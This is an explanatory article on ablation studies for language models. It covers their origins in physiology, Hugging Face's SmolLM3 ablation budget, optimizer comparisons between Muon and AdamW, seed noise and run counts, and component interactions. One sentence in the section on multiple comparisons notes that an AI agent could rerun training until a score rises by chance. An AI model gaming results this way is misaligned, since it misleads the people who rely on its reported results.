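# What ablation studies show about why AI design choices were made

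## What an ablation study is and which claims it can test

An ablation study is an experiment on the design of an AI system. Researchers remove, replace or add one part of a training setup, train the system again, and compare the result with a baseline, the system without the change. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, may run dozens of ablations before they commit to an expensive training run. They then cite the results as the reason for an architecture, a choice of data or a setting. Whether the results support that reason depends on what the developers are claiming, and they can make several claims in one sentence of a technical report.

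### What developers choose and what they measure

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a program feeds text through the network and adjusts the parameters so that the network predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) slightly better. Before training, developers have to choose an architecture, a data mixture and hyperparameters. The architecture is the layout of the network, such as how many layers it has and how information passes between them. Most current language models are variants of the transformer, an architecture from 2017 whose central operation, attention, lets the network draw on earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. The data mixture is the proportion of each kind of text in the training data. The hyperparameters are the settings of the training procedure,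 such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters.

Intuition is a poor guide to these choices. For example, training on scientific papers does not reliably make a model stronger and can make a small one weaker, even though the papers look like excellent training text. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), Hugging Face's account of how it trained the small open model SmolLM3, attributes this to the papers' narrow academic style. So developers run experiments, which require something to measure.

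The usual measure is the loss, the average penalty for the network's predictions. For a text of N tokens it is

L = −(1/N) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. A network that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of about 0.69. At one quarter the loss is about 1.39. Lower is better, and for many questions about architecture the loss tracks ability well enough.

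Loss is misleading in other comparisons. A network trained on Wikipedia reaches a lower loss than one trained on ordinary web pages because encyclopedia text is easier to predict, but the lower loss does not mean the network is more capable. If the developers change the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, the two losses are no longer measured over the same units of text. Averaging the loss over all text can also hide an improvement in mathematics.

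For these reasons developers add benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. MMLU has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 academic subjects, and PIQA tests common sense about physical objects. The score is the share of questions that the model gets right. A network early in training does badly on questions that list options A to D, so in its short experiments Hugging Face left the options out of the prompt. It computed how probable the network found the text of each candidate answer, corrected for the answer's length, and counted a success when the right answer scored highest. A success shows that the network rated the right answer above the others, but not that it would produce that answer if asked. The company's smallest experiments also left out the benchmarks that require a written solution in mathematics or code, so those experiments could not detect a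 change in that ability.

### From brain lesions to neural networks

The word "ablation" comes from physiology. In the early 1820s the French physiologist Pierre Flourens cut away the cerebellum of living animals layer by layer and watched what they could no longer do. They staggered as if drunk and had trouble standing, but seemed otherwise unaffected, and Flourens concluded that the cerebellum coordinates movement. Franz Joseph Gall, who had assigned the sexual instinct to the same organ, attacked the method. As *Franz Joseph Gall on the Cerebellum* recounts, he asked how anyone could be sure that the damage stopped at the edge of the missing tissue. He denied that the loss of a function shows that the missing part was solely responsible for it, and he doubted that any surgeon could perform exactly the same operation twice. Flourens was right about the cerebellum, but Gall's objections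 to the inference were good. They also apply to neural networks, where components affect one another and two runs of the same experiment differ by chance.

Later physiologists used ablation to locate vision in the occipital lobe and hearing in the temporal lobe, although *A Brief History of Simulation Neuroscience* describes low resolution and lack of specificity as weaknesses of the technique.

Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, brought the term into computing in a tutorial on speech understanding systems, given in 1974 and published in 1975. Engineers had built every component of such a system but could not tell how much each one contributed to the whole. They could find out by removing a component, provided that the system still worked in some fashion without it. In *Experiments In Speech Understanding System Control*, Paxton (1976) tested every combination of four two-way design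 choices, such as whether to take account of context when setting priorities, and ran each of the 16 resulting versions of the system on 60 simulated utterances. This design revealed interactions as well as separate effects. An interaction is the amount by which the joint effect of two changes differs from the sum of their separate effects.

In the 1980s, Paul Cohen and Adele Howe at the University of Massachusetts took a similar approach to a program that designed mechanical parts. They ran 125 experiments on different configurations of the program, removing selected components, because they had no other way to find out how interactions between components affected the designs. Many AI programs of the time stopped working when a component was removed. For those, Cohen and Howe suggested replacing a sophisticated component with a simple one, such as an exhaustive search, to see how much the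 sophisticated one helped.

Engineers wrote most of those programs by hand, so ablation only required removing a part. A neural network also has to be trained, and a researcher can remove the part before or after training. In *AutoAblation*, Sheikholeslami, Meister and colleagues (2021) define ablation as removal before training. They write C(M, {m}) for the configuration that trains a network M without a set {m} of its components. If M consists of four layers c₁, p₁, c₂ and d₁, then C(M, {c₁, p₁}) trains a network of only c₂ and d₁. A study is a set of such configurations, and the most common kind leaves out one component per run.

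The alternative is to switch the component off after training, for example by setting its output to zero, and leave every other parameter unchanged. Researchers who study the internal workings of trained networks often do this. It is also closer to what Flourens did, since his animals had grown up with a cerebellum. Switching a layer off shows how heavily the finished network relies on it, but testing whether the network needed the layer in the first place requires retraining without it, because the remaining layers may learn to do its work. The same layer can therefore look vital when switched off and dispensable after retraining. Many design choices also leave nothing to switch off. A learning rate, for example, acts only during training. To justify such a choice, a developer has to retrain, and from here on "ablation" always means an experiment with retraining.

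Retraining a model for an ablation costs money, and some researchers skip it. Sheikholeslami and colleagues complained that researchers who propose a new architecture or training procedure may credit the whole gain to their changes without running any ablation. They blamed the extra computing time and the work of maintaining several nearly identical copies of the code.

### SmolLM3's ablations and what they cost

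Hugging Face chose parts of SmolLM3's design without ablations. The model has 3 billion parameters, and its final training run covered 11 trillion tokens. Hugging Face wanted it to fit on a phone and had roughly three months for the work, which determined its size and ruled out some more complex architectures. The company also did not use one promising form of attention because its training software did not yet support it.

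For most of the remaining architectural questions, the company used proxy runs, which are small training runs used to predict which option will perform best in a large one. The main baseline was a transformer with 1 billion parameters, based on the architecture of Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, and each run covered 45 billion tokens. That takes about a day and a half on eight H100s, a type of Nvidia chip for AI work, or roughly 300 GPU hours (one GPU hour is one chip running for one hour). In other ablations, the team trained the full 3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, less than one percent of the text in the final run.

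A single configuration file describes the baseline. One block sets the training data to 70 percent educational web pages, 20 percent Python code and 10 percent mathematics. Another sets the architecture, with 16 layers and 32 attention heads (units that each carry out attention separately). A third contains settings such as the learning rate, which rises to 0.0005 over the first 2,000 updates and then falls. To test an architectural idea, the team edits only the architecture block, trains again, and compares the new loss curve and benchmark scores with the old ones. One such edit just changed "false" to "true". To test data, the team varies the mixture and keeps the architecture fixed.

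Ablation studies try to change one thing at a time because after two changes nobody can tell which one produced the improvement. This rule can be hard to follow. In the baseline, groups of attention heads share some of their parameters. Giving every head its own would have increased the network to 1.34 billion parameters, over 100 million more than the baseline. To keep the sizes comparable, the team cut two of the 16 layers, so the test changed both the parameter sharing and the number of layers.

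Hugging Face ran more than 100 ablations for SmolLM3 and published how much compute they used. In the table, mid-training is a phase that follows the main training phase and uses a different selection of text.

| Phase | GPUs | Days | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main pretraining run | 384 | 30 | 276,480 |
| Ablations for pretraining | 192 | 15 | 69,120 |
| Ablations for mid-training | 192 | 10 | 46,080 |
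| Restart and debugging | 384, then 192 | 3, then 4 | 46,080 |
| Total | | | 437,760 |

Ablations and debugging took 161,280 GPU hours, 58 percent of the 276,480 used for the main run. That figure includes the GPU hours lost to a fault that forced the team to restart the main run. Without them, the ablations took 115,200 GPU hours, about 42 percent of the main run. (The company's text gives 20 days of pretraining ablations and its table gives 15; the GPU hours match the table.) This is a lot of compute for experiments on small models, but a hundred tests at full size would have taken some 27 million GPU hours. Developers therefore have little choice but to use small runs to predict what will work in large ones.

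### Four claims in one sentence

The one-word edit enabled document masking. A network trains on fixed-length sequences, 4,096 tokens in this case, and most documents are much shorter. Developers therefore join documents end to end and cut the result into equal pieces, so a Python script may share a sequence with a granola bar recipe. Attention then lets the network use the recipe while it predicts the code. Document masking blocks attention between documents.

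Suppose a developer writes that a model uses document masking because masking lowers the loss by keeping out noise from unrelated documents. The sentence contains four claims:

1. The effect claim: masking lowered the loss in the runs where the developer compared it with the baseline.
2. The transfer claim: masking also lowers the loss in the full-size training run.
3. The mechanism claim: masking lowers the loss because it keeps out noise from unrelated documents.
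4. The decision claim: the developer adopted masking for that reason.

Claim 1 can be true while claim 2 is false. Zhu and colleagues (2025), whose work Hugging Face discusses, found that masking lowered perplexity, a measure that rises and falls with the loss. When Hugging Face tried masking on its own 1-billion-parameter baseline, the loss curves were identical and the benchmark scores were too, except for a small gain on PIQA. Meta had also seen little effect on short sequences when it trained Llama 3. The improvement did not carry over even from one team's experiments to another's, so a developer who knew only the first result would have had weak grounds for expecting it in a full-size run.

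Even if masking does lower the loss at full size, claim 3 may still be false. Zhao and colleagues (2024) attribute the benefit to the removal of noise from unrelated text. Zhu and colleagues instead propose that networks train better on shorter contexts, and masking shortens the stretch of text that the average token can draw on. Comparing a masked run with an unmasked one cannot show which explanation is right, since both predict the same result. An ablation that kept contexts as short as in the masked run, but let them cross document boundaries, might. If the benefit remained, noise from other documents would be a poor explanation of it.

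Even if the noise explanation is also correct, Claim 4 can still fail, as it would for SmolLM3. Hugging Face used document masking throughout the training run and says it did so for speed, because masking saves time once the sequences grow from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens late in training. Its small ablation had found almost no benefit from masking on short text. The ablation did give reassurance that masking did no harm, which was enough under the company's rule that a harmless change may be adopted for some other benefit. The noise in unrelated documents was therefore not why Hugging Face chose masking, even if it explains how masking affects the network.

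Even the explanation based on speed comes from a document the company published after training ended. A post hoc rationale is a reason that someone comes up with after seeing the result and presents as if it had guided the choice. Nothing suggests that this explanation is one, but the company itself says that published reports on model training tend to apply "a bit of rosy retrospection".

The decision claim can also be true when the mechanism claim is false, because a team can sincerely adopt a component for a reason that turns out to be mistaken. Evidence that the team was honest about its reason is therefore not evidence about how the network works.

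An ablation tests an effect claim directly. It supports or undermines a transfer claim only by extrapolation, unless the developers repeat the comparison at full size. For SmolLM3, that would have taken another 276,480 GPU hours for each alternative. An ablation can test a mechanism claim if the experimenter finds a change for which the rival explanations predict different results. It cannot establish a decision claim, because the runs would have given the same numbers whatever the developers' reasons were. Establishing a decision claim requires records of what the developers knew and when. The following sections discuss the four claims in this order, beginning with whether the comparison behind an effect claim was fair.

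## Making the comparison fair and telling an effect from noise

A claim that a change had an effect rests on the difference in score between the baseline and the changed version. That difference is misleading if the experimenter gave one version an advantage unrelated to the change, or if the difference is no larger than the gap between two runs of the same setup.

### Removing, replacing or adding a part

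Mamba2 is a language-model architecture that, instead of using attention, reads text in order and carries a compressed summary forward from token to token. Gated linear attention (GLA) works in a broadly similar way but performs worse. Most of the gap comes from a small component in Mamba2 that blends each token's representation with those of its close neighbours, rather than from a better summary. When Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, removed this component, Mamba2 fell to the level of GLA. When Allen-Zhu added a similar layer to GLA, it caught up with Mamba2.

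The removal alone would have been weaker evidence, since a network designed around a component may do badly without it only because its other parts were built to rely on it. The addition rules out that explanation, because GLA was not designed around the layer and still improved. The effect also depends on the network. When Allen-Zhu removed the same kind of component from a third architecture, GDN, performance barely changed, apparently because other parts of GDN already do some of the blending.

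An experimenter who removes a component has to decide what, if anything, to put in its place. In Allen-Zhu's layers, the network learns how much weight to give each neighbour, but a layer that averages the neighbours with random weights also works very well. Deleting the layer will therefore show that it matters a great deal, while replacing the learned weights with random ones will show that learning them matters much less. Both results are correct, but a reader who sees only the first may credit the learning.

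### Equal parameters, equal computation or equal time

Deleting a part usually makes a network smaller and reduces the computation it needs, so some of the drop in performance may be due to the smaller size. Experimenters compensate by holding a quantity such as the parameter count equal. When Hugging Face gave every attention head its own parameters, for example, it cut two layers to keep the parameter count level. But equalising parameters may make the amount of computation unequal. This conflict is greatest for mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) trained one with 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion act on any one token. An ordinary network with 3 billion parameters would use roughly the same computation per token with a tenth of the parameters, while one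 with 30 billion would have the same number of parameters but use ten times the computation. The mixture-of-experts model could easily outperform the smaller network and do worse than the larger one.

Comparisons of optimizers avoid this problem because the network stays the same, but the optimizers may use different amounts of computation. An optimizer is the rule that turns the network's errors into parameter updates. AdamW, the standard choice for years, scales the update of each parameter separately. Muon, introduced in 2024, treats each matrix of parameters as a whole and evens out the update across its directions, which takes extra computation at every step.

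Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, used both optimizers to train two small language models and an image classifier. They trained the classifier on two versions of a data set, one with equal numbers of images per class and one with unequal numbers. They ran each combination five times and averaged the loss over the whole course of training.

| Model | Better at equal data | Better at equal time |
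|---|---|---|
| Language, 17.7 million parameters | Muon, by 3.3% | AdamW, by 7.0% |
| Language, 33.6 million parameters | Muon, by 4.5% | AdamW, by 3.4% |
| Images, balanced classes | Muon, by 17.0% | Muon, by 19.7% |
| Images, unbalanced classes | Muon, by 22.4% | Muon, by 22.3% |

On language, Muon did better than AdamW when both trained on the same number of tokens, but worse when both trained for the same amount of time. Muon processed tokens at less than half AdamW's speed, and its advantage per token was too small to make up for that.

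The results in the equal-time column depend partly on the software used. In the basic implementation that Akhtar and colleagues used, the Muon optimizer took 56 to 70 percent of the training time, compared with 6 to 9 percent for AdamW. Good implementations on larger models can bring the overhead of such optimizers below 10 percent, which would make the two columns nearly the same.

The column probably also understates Muon's performance. On language, both optimizers followed a 5,000-update schedule in which the learning rate falls towards the end, and much of the improvement in loss tends to come during that fall. When AdamW finished, Muon had done fewer than half of its updates and its learning rate was still high. In *AdamW or Muon?*, the blogger lucaslingle avoids this problem by giving Muon fewer updates from the start, so that both runs finish their schedules in the same number of hours.

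Even with the budget settled, the result of a comparison can depend on when the experimenter measures it. Developers usually fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on narrower material. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) found that changing the amount of text in the main training run changed which optimizer gave better results after fine-tuning. The experimenters had tuned the learning rate separately for each optimizer and picked the base model with the lowest loss, so poor tuning is not an obvious explanation.

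### One setting for both arms or the best setting for each

For many changes, the rule of changing one thing at a time conflicts with another that sounds just as reasonable, which is to give both arms their best chance. Let h stand for the hyperparameters, and let L₀(h) and L₁(h) be the losses of the baseline and the changed version at those settings. An experimenter who changes only one thing measures

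L₀(h) − L₁(h), at a single h.

An experimenter who tunes both arms measures

min L₀(h) − min L₁(h), with each minimum taken over all h.

These two quantities can have opposite signs. The first understates the benefit of the change if h suits the baseline, and overstates it if the inventor of the change picked h to suit the change.

In *Tune the Baseline First*, Xin (2026) measured the benefit of a proposed refinement to Muon's weight decay before and after tuning the settings for each version. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each update, which keeps the parameters from growing without limit. The refinement weakens the decay as the learning rate falls. With shared settings, it lowered the loss by 0.035 bits per byte (the loss per unit of raw text, which does not depend on the tokenizer). This is a compute-equivalent gain of 1.52, meaning that training without the refinement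 would need 1.52 times the computation to do as well. Xin then tuned the learning rate and weight decay for each version and trained each one four more times at its best settings. The difference fell to 0.0026 bits per byte, a compute-equivalent gain of 1.03, so more than 90 percent of the original benefit had come from the choice of settings.

The reason is instructive. Over a whole run the refined version applies only about 73 percent as much decay in total, although the number in the configuration file is the same. The shared setting called for far too much decay. The best value was about a fifth of it for the plain version and about a quarter for the refined one. So the refined version won largely because it did less of something harmful, and turning down the plain version's decay achieved nearly the same. The experimenter had changed one line of code, but two things about the training.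 (With a different learning-rate schedule the best values did not fit this account, and Xin leaves that open.)

These models were tiny, with 1.9 million parameters active per token. At two larger sizes, up to 15 million, more of the benefit remained after tuning, but Xin ran those comparisons only once per setting.

The right quantity depends on the claim. A developer who will add a change to an existing setup without adjusting the settings needs the difference measured at fixed settings. But most developers tune before an expensive run, and a claim that one method is better than another is normally about the difference after both arms are tuned. Tuning both arms means that more than one thing may differ between them, but little is lost here, because using the same settings did not amount to treating the arms equally.

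When both arms are tuned, the result can also depend on how much tuning each gets. Akhtar and colleagues tried 23 settings per optimizer on each task, then calculated how well a smaller search would have done. With a single setting drawn at random, the average result was 13.7 percent worse than the best of the 23 for Muon and 7.5 percent worse for AdamW. With ten settings, the gaps were 0.7 percent for Muon and 0.1 percent for AdamW. A method that wins after a long search can therefore lose after a short one. Even with equal numbers of trials, one method may have an advantage because its candidate settings happen to lie closer to its best setting.

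Experimenters who can't tune every arm can still tune the one their claim depends on and report which one they tuned. *Distance-Aware Muon* (2026) proposes automatic ways to set Muon's step size, and its main comparison is with ordinary Muon at the best learning rate found in a search. It also includes AdamW, but warns that this baseline was not tuned separately. The comparison with Muon is therefore trustworthy, but the one with AdamW is weak evidence.

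### How the claimed speed-ups over AdamW shrank

By 2025 many papers had proposed replacements for AdamW, and a good number claimed to reach the same loss in half the training. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) suspected that the AdamW baselines were poorly tuned. Several of the papers had taken their AdamW settings from the published recipe for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. When Wen and colleagues tuned only the learning rate in that recipe, for a model with 100 million parameters, AdamW became about twice as fast. An optimizer no better than AdamW could therefore have shown a twofold speed-up if its inventor had tuned it but not the baseline.

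Their own comparison covered AdamW and ten rivals on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They varied the amount of text from one to eight times the "Chinchilla" amount, roughly 20 tokens per parameter, which a study from 2022 had found to be the best use of a fixed amount of computation. They tuned in three phases:

1. For each optimizer, in six combinations of model size and data, they varied one hyperparameter at a time over a grid. They kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and went round again until nothing improved.
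2. They identified the hyperparameters whose best values shifted with size or data, and searched only those in six more combinations. AdamW had four such hyperparameters and Muon had one, the learning rate.
3. They fitted a formula to the best values and used it to set the hyperparameters at 1.2 billion parameters. As a check, they ran the full search for AdamW at that size. The formula's settings came within 0.003 of the best loss.

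To express the results as speed-ups, they fitted a curve to AdamW's loss as a function of the number of training tokens D,

L(D) = αD^(−B) + β,

and read off how many tokens AdamW would need to match a rival. If a rival reaches with 10 billion tokens a loss for which AdamW needs 13 billion, its speed-up is 1.3.

No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. Sophia, which its inventors had claimed was twice as fast, showed no significant speed-up on models below half a billion parameters. SOAP's inventors had tuned their baseline separately, and their claim of a 1.4-times speed-up was among those that held up best. Muon and SOAP were fairly consistently faster than AdamW, by a factor of about 1.3 on the smaller models and about 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters.

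The study also shows that a little mistuning can reverse a ranking. SOAP lost its lead over Mars, a weaker optimizer, when its learning rate was set to twice the best value. The best weight decay was about 0.6 for the Lion optimizer and 0.1 for AdamW, so a shared value would have handicapped one of them. Loss curves also crossed late in training, so comparing the optimizers halfway through could give the wrong ranking.

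A search that varies one hyperparameter at a time can stall when the good settings lie along a diagonal, because improvement then requires changing two values together. Xin describes the good combinations of learning rate and weight decay as lying on such a diagonal, and searched over their product for that reason. So the baselines of Wen and colleagues are much better than those they criticise, but may not be the best possible. A parallel study by Semenov and colleagues, also from 2025, reached a different ranking, with Mars ahead of Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to batch size, the amount of text behind each update. The most thoroughly tuned runs by Semenov and colleagues used at most 100,000 tokens per update, while those by Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Both are fair choices, and a developer should give more weight to the study whose batch size is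 closer to that of the planned run.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the first study's figure of 1.1 applies to Muon combined with weight decay. The paper replaced weight decay with Hyperball, a rule that holds the overall size of each parameter matrix fixed. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon was 20 to 30 percent faster than AdamW with this rule, against about 10 percent with weight decay. But the AdamW baseline did not use Hyperball, so the larger gain reflects both the change of optimizer and the new rule. A public benchmark cited in the paper tests all four combinations. To reach about the same loss, AdamW took 5,625 steps with weight decay and 4,875 with Hyperball, while Muon took 3,325 with either. Muon's lead there is a factor of 1.69 with weight decay and at most 1.47 with Hyperball. The 1.69 somewhat overstates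 Muon's lead, because the benchmark's Muon entry was tuned and its AdamW entry came from a single run.

At commercial model sizes, a full search of the settings for each optimizer costs too much. Khona and colleagues at Nvidia, who trained models with up to 72 billion parameters, instead scaled Muon's updates to the typical size of AdamW's and reused AdamW's learning rate. This removes the crudest mismatch, but all runs still shared a weight decay of 0.1. Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW. In the largest comparison, though, the Muon run also used batches twice as large and built up to them gradually, which the AdamW run did not. This design is sensible for testing whether Muon makes large batches usable, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the optimizer because three things changed at once. Muon scored 4.5 points higher on the coding average and 3.3 points lower on the mathematics average,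 but the scores had no error bars, so we can't tell whether either difference is real.

### How much identical runs differ

Training starts from random parameter values and usually presents the text in random order. A number called the seed determines both. Repeating a run with only the seed changed shows how much of a difference between two scores could be due to chance.

Loss varies little between runs. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation of 0.0082 across five runs of a 300-million-parameter model. Varying only the initial values gave 0.0076 and varying only the order of the data gave 0.0072, so fixing one of the two barely reduces the variation. That model was trained on only 200 million tokens, and longer runs may vary less. Still, the standard deviation is well above the 0.003 threshold Wen and colleagues used to accept a new setting, so some of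 the settings they accepted may have passed by chance.

Allen-Zhu found that chance alone can change benchmark accuracy by 2 to 4 points in models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, a common size in academic work. Many papers on architecture report gains of about 2 points. Averages over several benchmarks are steadier. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), the standard deviation of such an average across training seeds was 0.41 to 0.56 points at 1.34 billion parameters and 0.03 to 0.09 at 3.33 billion. But each estimate comes from only three runs, so the true standard deviation could plausibly be anything from half the estimate to six times it. One of the larger models had a standard deviation of 0.09 across training seeds but 0.45 when the experimenters redrew the random sample of training text, so rerunning it with new seeds on the same sample would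 have missed most of the noise.

Fine-tuning adds its own noise. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) fine-tuned 1.2-billion-parameter models three times each and found standard deviations of 0.4 to 2.8 points on tests of mathematics and programming. In one comparison, AdamW scored 18.3 on a programming test and Muon scored 17.5, with standard deviations of 2.8 and 2.0. The 0.8-point gap is smaller than either standard deviation, so it isn't a good reason to choose AdamW over Muon.

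Many papers print an error bar, but often the wrong one. It measures how much a score would change if the benchmark had contained other questions of the same kind, so it shrinks as the benchmark grows, but it doesn't measure how much the score would change if the developers trained the model again. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) illustrates the general mistake with a million data packets from one simulation, which count as only one experiment. Similarly, 14,000 questions put to one trained network amount to one observation of the training method. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) gives an example from language models. The usual error bar on its benchmark was 3.4 points either way. When the team repeated a fine-tuning run with other seeds, it found that the variation from training was roughly twice as large, and larger than differences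 it had already been reporting.

### How many runs an effect needs

Suppose that a benchmark average has a seed standard deviation σ of 0.5 points, close to the figures for the 1.34-billion-parameter models, and that a change truly improves it by δ = 0.5 points. By convention, an experimenter wants at most a 5 percent chance of declaring an effect when there is none, and at least an 80 percent chance (the power of the test) of detecting a real one. The number of runs needed in each arm is

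n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · σ² / δ²,

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to 5 percent and 80 percent. With σ equal to δ, this gives 15.7, or about 16 runs per arm. A gain of 0.25 points would take four times as many.

The next table shows how well smaller experiments detect the same gain of 0.5 points. It assumes that the experimenter already knows σ. Having to estimate σ from the same few runs makes detection less reliable.

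| Runs per arm | Chance of detecting the gain | Chance that the better version scores lower |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 24% |
| 3 | 23% | 11% |
| 5 | 35% | 6% |
| 10 | 61% | 1% |
| 16 | 81% | 0.2% |

Running each arm 16 times would take too much compute for most design choices. Hugging Face's smallest runs took 300 GPU hours each, so 16 runs of the baseline or of any one change would take 4,800 GPU hours. The company's whole budget for pretraining ablations, 69,120 GPU hours, would have covered the baseline and about 13 changes.

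When an experimenter tries many changes once each, the best one can look like an improvement by chance. Suppose twenty changes have no effect, each gets one run, and the scores vary randomly around a precisely known baseline with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The highest of the twenty scores will on average be 1.87 standard deviations above the baseline, or about 0.9 points. With a hundred changes, it will be about 1.25 points above. A gain of 0.98 points would count as statistically significant for a single change chosen in advance, but at least one of twenty useless changes will reach it about 40 percent of the time. An AI agent can exploit the same effect by rerunning training until the score rises.

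Luck affects tuning too, because the best of 23 settings probably did well partly by luck. The remedy is to choose settings with one set of runs and measure them with another, since a change that won only by luck has an expected advantage of zero in a new run. Akhtar and colleagues picked their settings on one seed, trained the winners on five new seeds, and opened the final test data only after making every choice.

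### What to do with fewer runs

The easiest improvement is to pair the runs by giving both arms the same seed, so that they see the same text in the same order and, where the change allows it, start from the same parameter values. Some of the random variation then affects both scores equally and cancels in the difference. If ρ is the correlation between the paired scores, the variance of their difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ) instead of 2σ². *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether a 3-billion-parameter model benefits from a short first phase of training on artificial sequences. Across three seeds, the baseline scored 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, and the gains over it were 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7. The standard deviation of the gain was about a third of what unrelated runs would have given, so its variance was about a ninth. If pairing worked as well in the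 example above, about two pairs would be as precise as 16 unpaired runs per arm. Three pairs are too few to estimate this reduction reliably, and pairing does not always make an effect clear. In the same experiment, the gain on a test of grammar ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points.

A steadier measure can also make up for some of the missing runs. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained twenty models with 1 billion parameters, ten with different initial values and ten with different data orders, and tested the versions saved during training. Scores varied a good deal even within one run. Accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, varied over a range of 1.7 points across the last 30 saved versions of a 1-billion-parameter model. The benchmarks that varied most within a run were generally also those that varied most between seeds, so a developer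 can identify the less reliable ones from a single training run.

They then compared the noise of each benchmark with its signal, the spread of scores among different models. Scoring the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, instead of counting correct answers, raised the ratio of signal to noise from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and from 2.0 to 41.8 on the programming test MBPP. Small models get nearly everything wrong on such tests, but the probability they give to the correct answer still varies. Keeping only the 16 most informative of MMLU's 57 subjects gave a better ratio than using all of them. Averaging the scores of the last few saved versions of a model also helped, though it cannot remove luck that affects the entire run. A steadier measure may, however, be further from what the developers care about.

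The remaining runs should go first to repeating the baseline, because when many changes are compared with one baseline, an unlucky baseline run makes every change look better than it is. A standard rule for comparing k changes with one baseline is to run the baseline about √k times as often as each change, or four to five times as often for twenty changes. After that, it makes sense to screen all the changes once and repeat only the most promising ones with new seeds. Krishnamachari recommends a practical minimum of ten seeds per configuration and a main measure chosen before the results come in. Ten seeds is unrealistic for large training runs, but choosing the measure in advance requires no extra runs.

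A table with one run per row is still good evidence of large effects if someone has measured the noise in a comparable setup. *IMU-1* (2026) lists the training loss of a small model as its developers add one change after another. Replacing AdamW with a variant of Muon, which had its own learning rates, lowered the loss from 3.250 to 3.156. Adding a modified form of weight decay lowered it further to 3.125. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.0082, as reported for the 300-million-parameter model, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 0.0116. The first drop is about eight times that, and the second is a little under three times. Chance is very unlikely to explain the first drop. The second probably reflects a real difference too, but that conclusion depends much more on whether the 300-million-parameter model's noise figure applies here.

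Single runs can also be good enough for choosing between two options when they are too weak to show that one is better. If both options require the same resources and the developers have to pick one, they should pick the one with the higher score. In the example above, this would be the right choice 76 percent of the time with one run per arm, and a wrong choice would lower performance by half a point. Stating in a technical report that the chosen option improves performance requires stronger evidence, since a single pair of runs had only an 11 percent chance of establishing that.

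The same caution applies to a result of no difference, such as the one that reassured Hugging Face about document masking. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 points and each version is run only once, two equal scores are compatible with a true loss of up to 1.4 points.

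## Separating components that affect each other

A change that reliably adds two points to one network may add five to another, or none, because its effect depends on what else the developers had already chosen. When Allen-Zhu removed the same kind of component from Mamba2 and from GDN, only Mamba2 got much worse. So there may be no single answer to how much each part contributed to a finished model, even when the comparisons are fair and the noise is negligible.

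### Adding one part or removing one part

An add-one-in ablation starts from a baseline that has none of the parts under study and adds one of them. A leave-one-out ablation starts from the complete system and takes one away. Let v be the score with the listed parts present. For two parts, A and B:

- add-one-in effect of A = v(A) − v(neither)
- leave-one-out effect of A = v(AB) − v(B)
- interaction = v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither)

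The interaction is the leave-one-out effect minus the add-one-in effect. If it is zero, the two methods agree and the separate effects add up to the joint effect. The next table shows two invented cases where the interaction is not zero.

| | Redundant parts | Complementary parts |
|---|---|---|
| Score with neither | 60 | 60 |
| Score with A only | 68 | 60 |
| Score with B only | 68 | 60 |
| Score with both | 69 | 69 |
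| Add-one-in effect of each part | 8 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out effect of each part | 1 | 9 |
| Interaction | −7 | +9 |

The redundant parts might be two remedies for the same instability. Their separate gains in add-one-in ablations sum to 16 points, but together they add only 9. Leave-one-out ablations make both parts look nearly worthless, and a developer who therefore removed both would lose all 9 points. The complementary parts might be a new kind of layer and the starting values it needs to train. A developer who tests each addition separately will reject both, but in leave-one-out ablations, removing either part eliminates the entire gain, so each appears responsible for all of it.

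An interaction is calculated from four noisy scores, so with one run of each version, its standard deviation is twice that of a single score. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 points across seeds, the interaction's is 1 point. Interactions of −7 and +9 are then far too large to be noise, but an interaction of 1 point can't be distinguished from it.

The interaction also depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose two changes each halve the share of wrong answers, with or without the other. Accuracy then rises from 60 percent to 80 with either change and to 90 with both. The interaction is −10 percentage points, although neither change makes the other less effective at reducing errors. Effects that act as multipliers should be multiplied, or equivalently added as logarithms, before the parts are called redundant.

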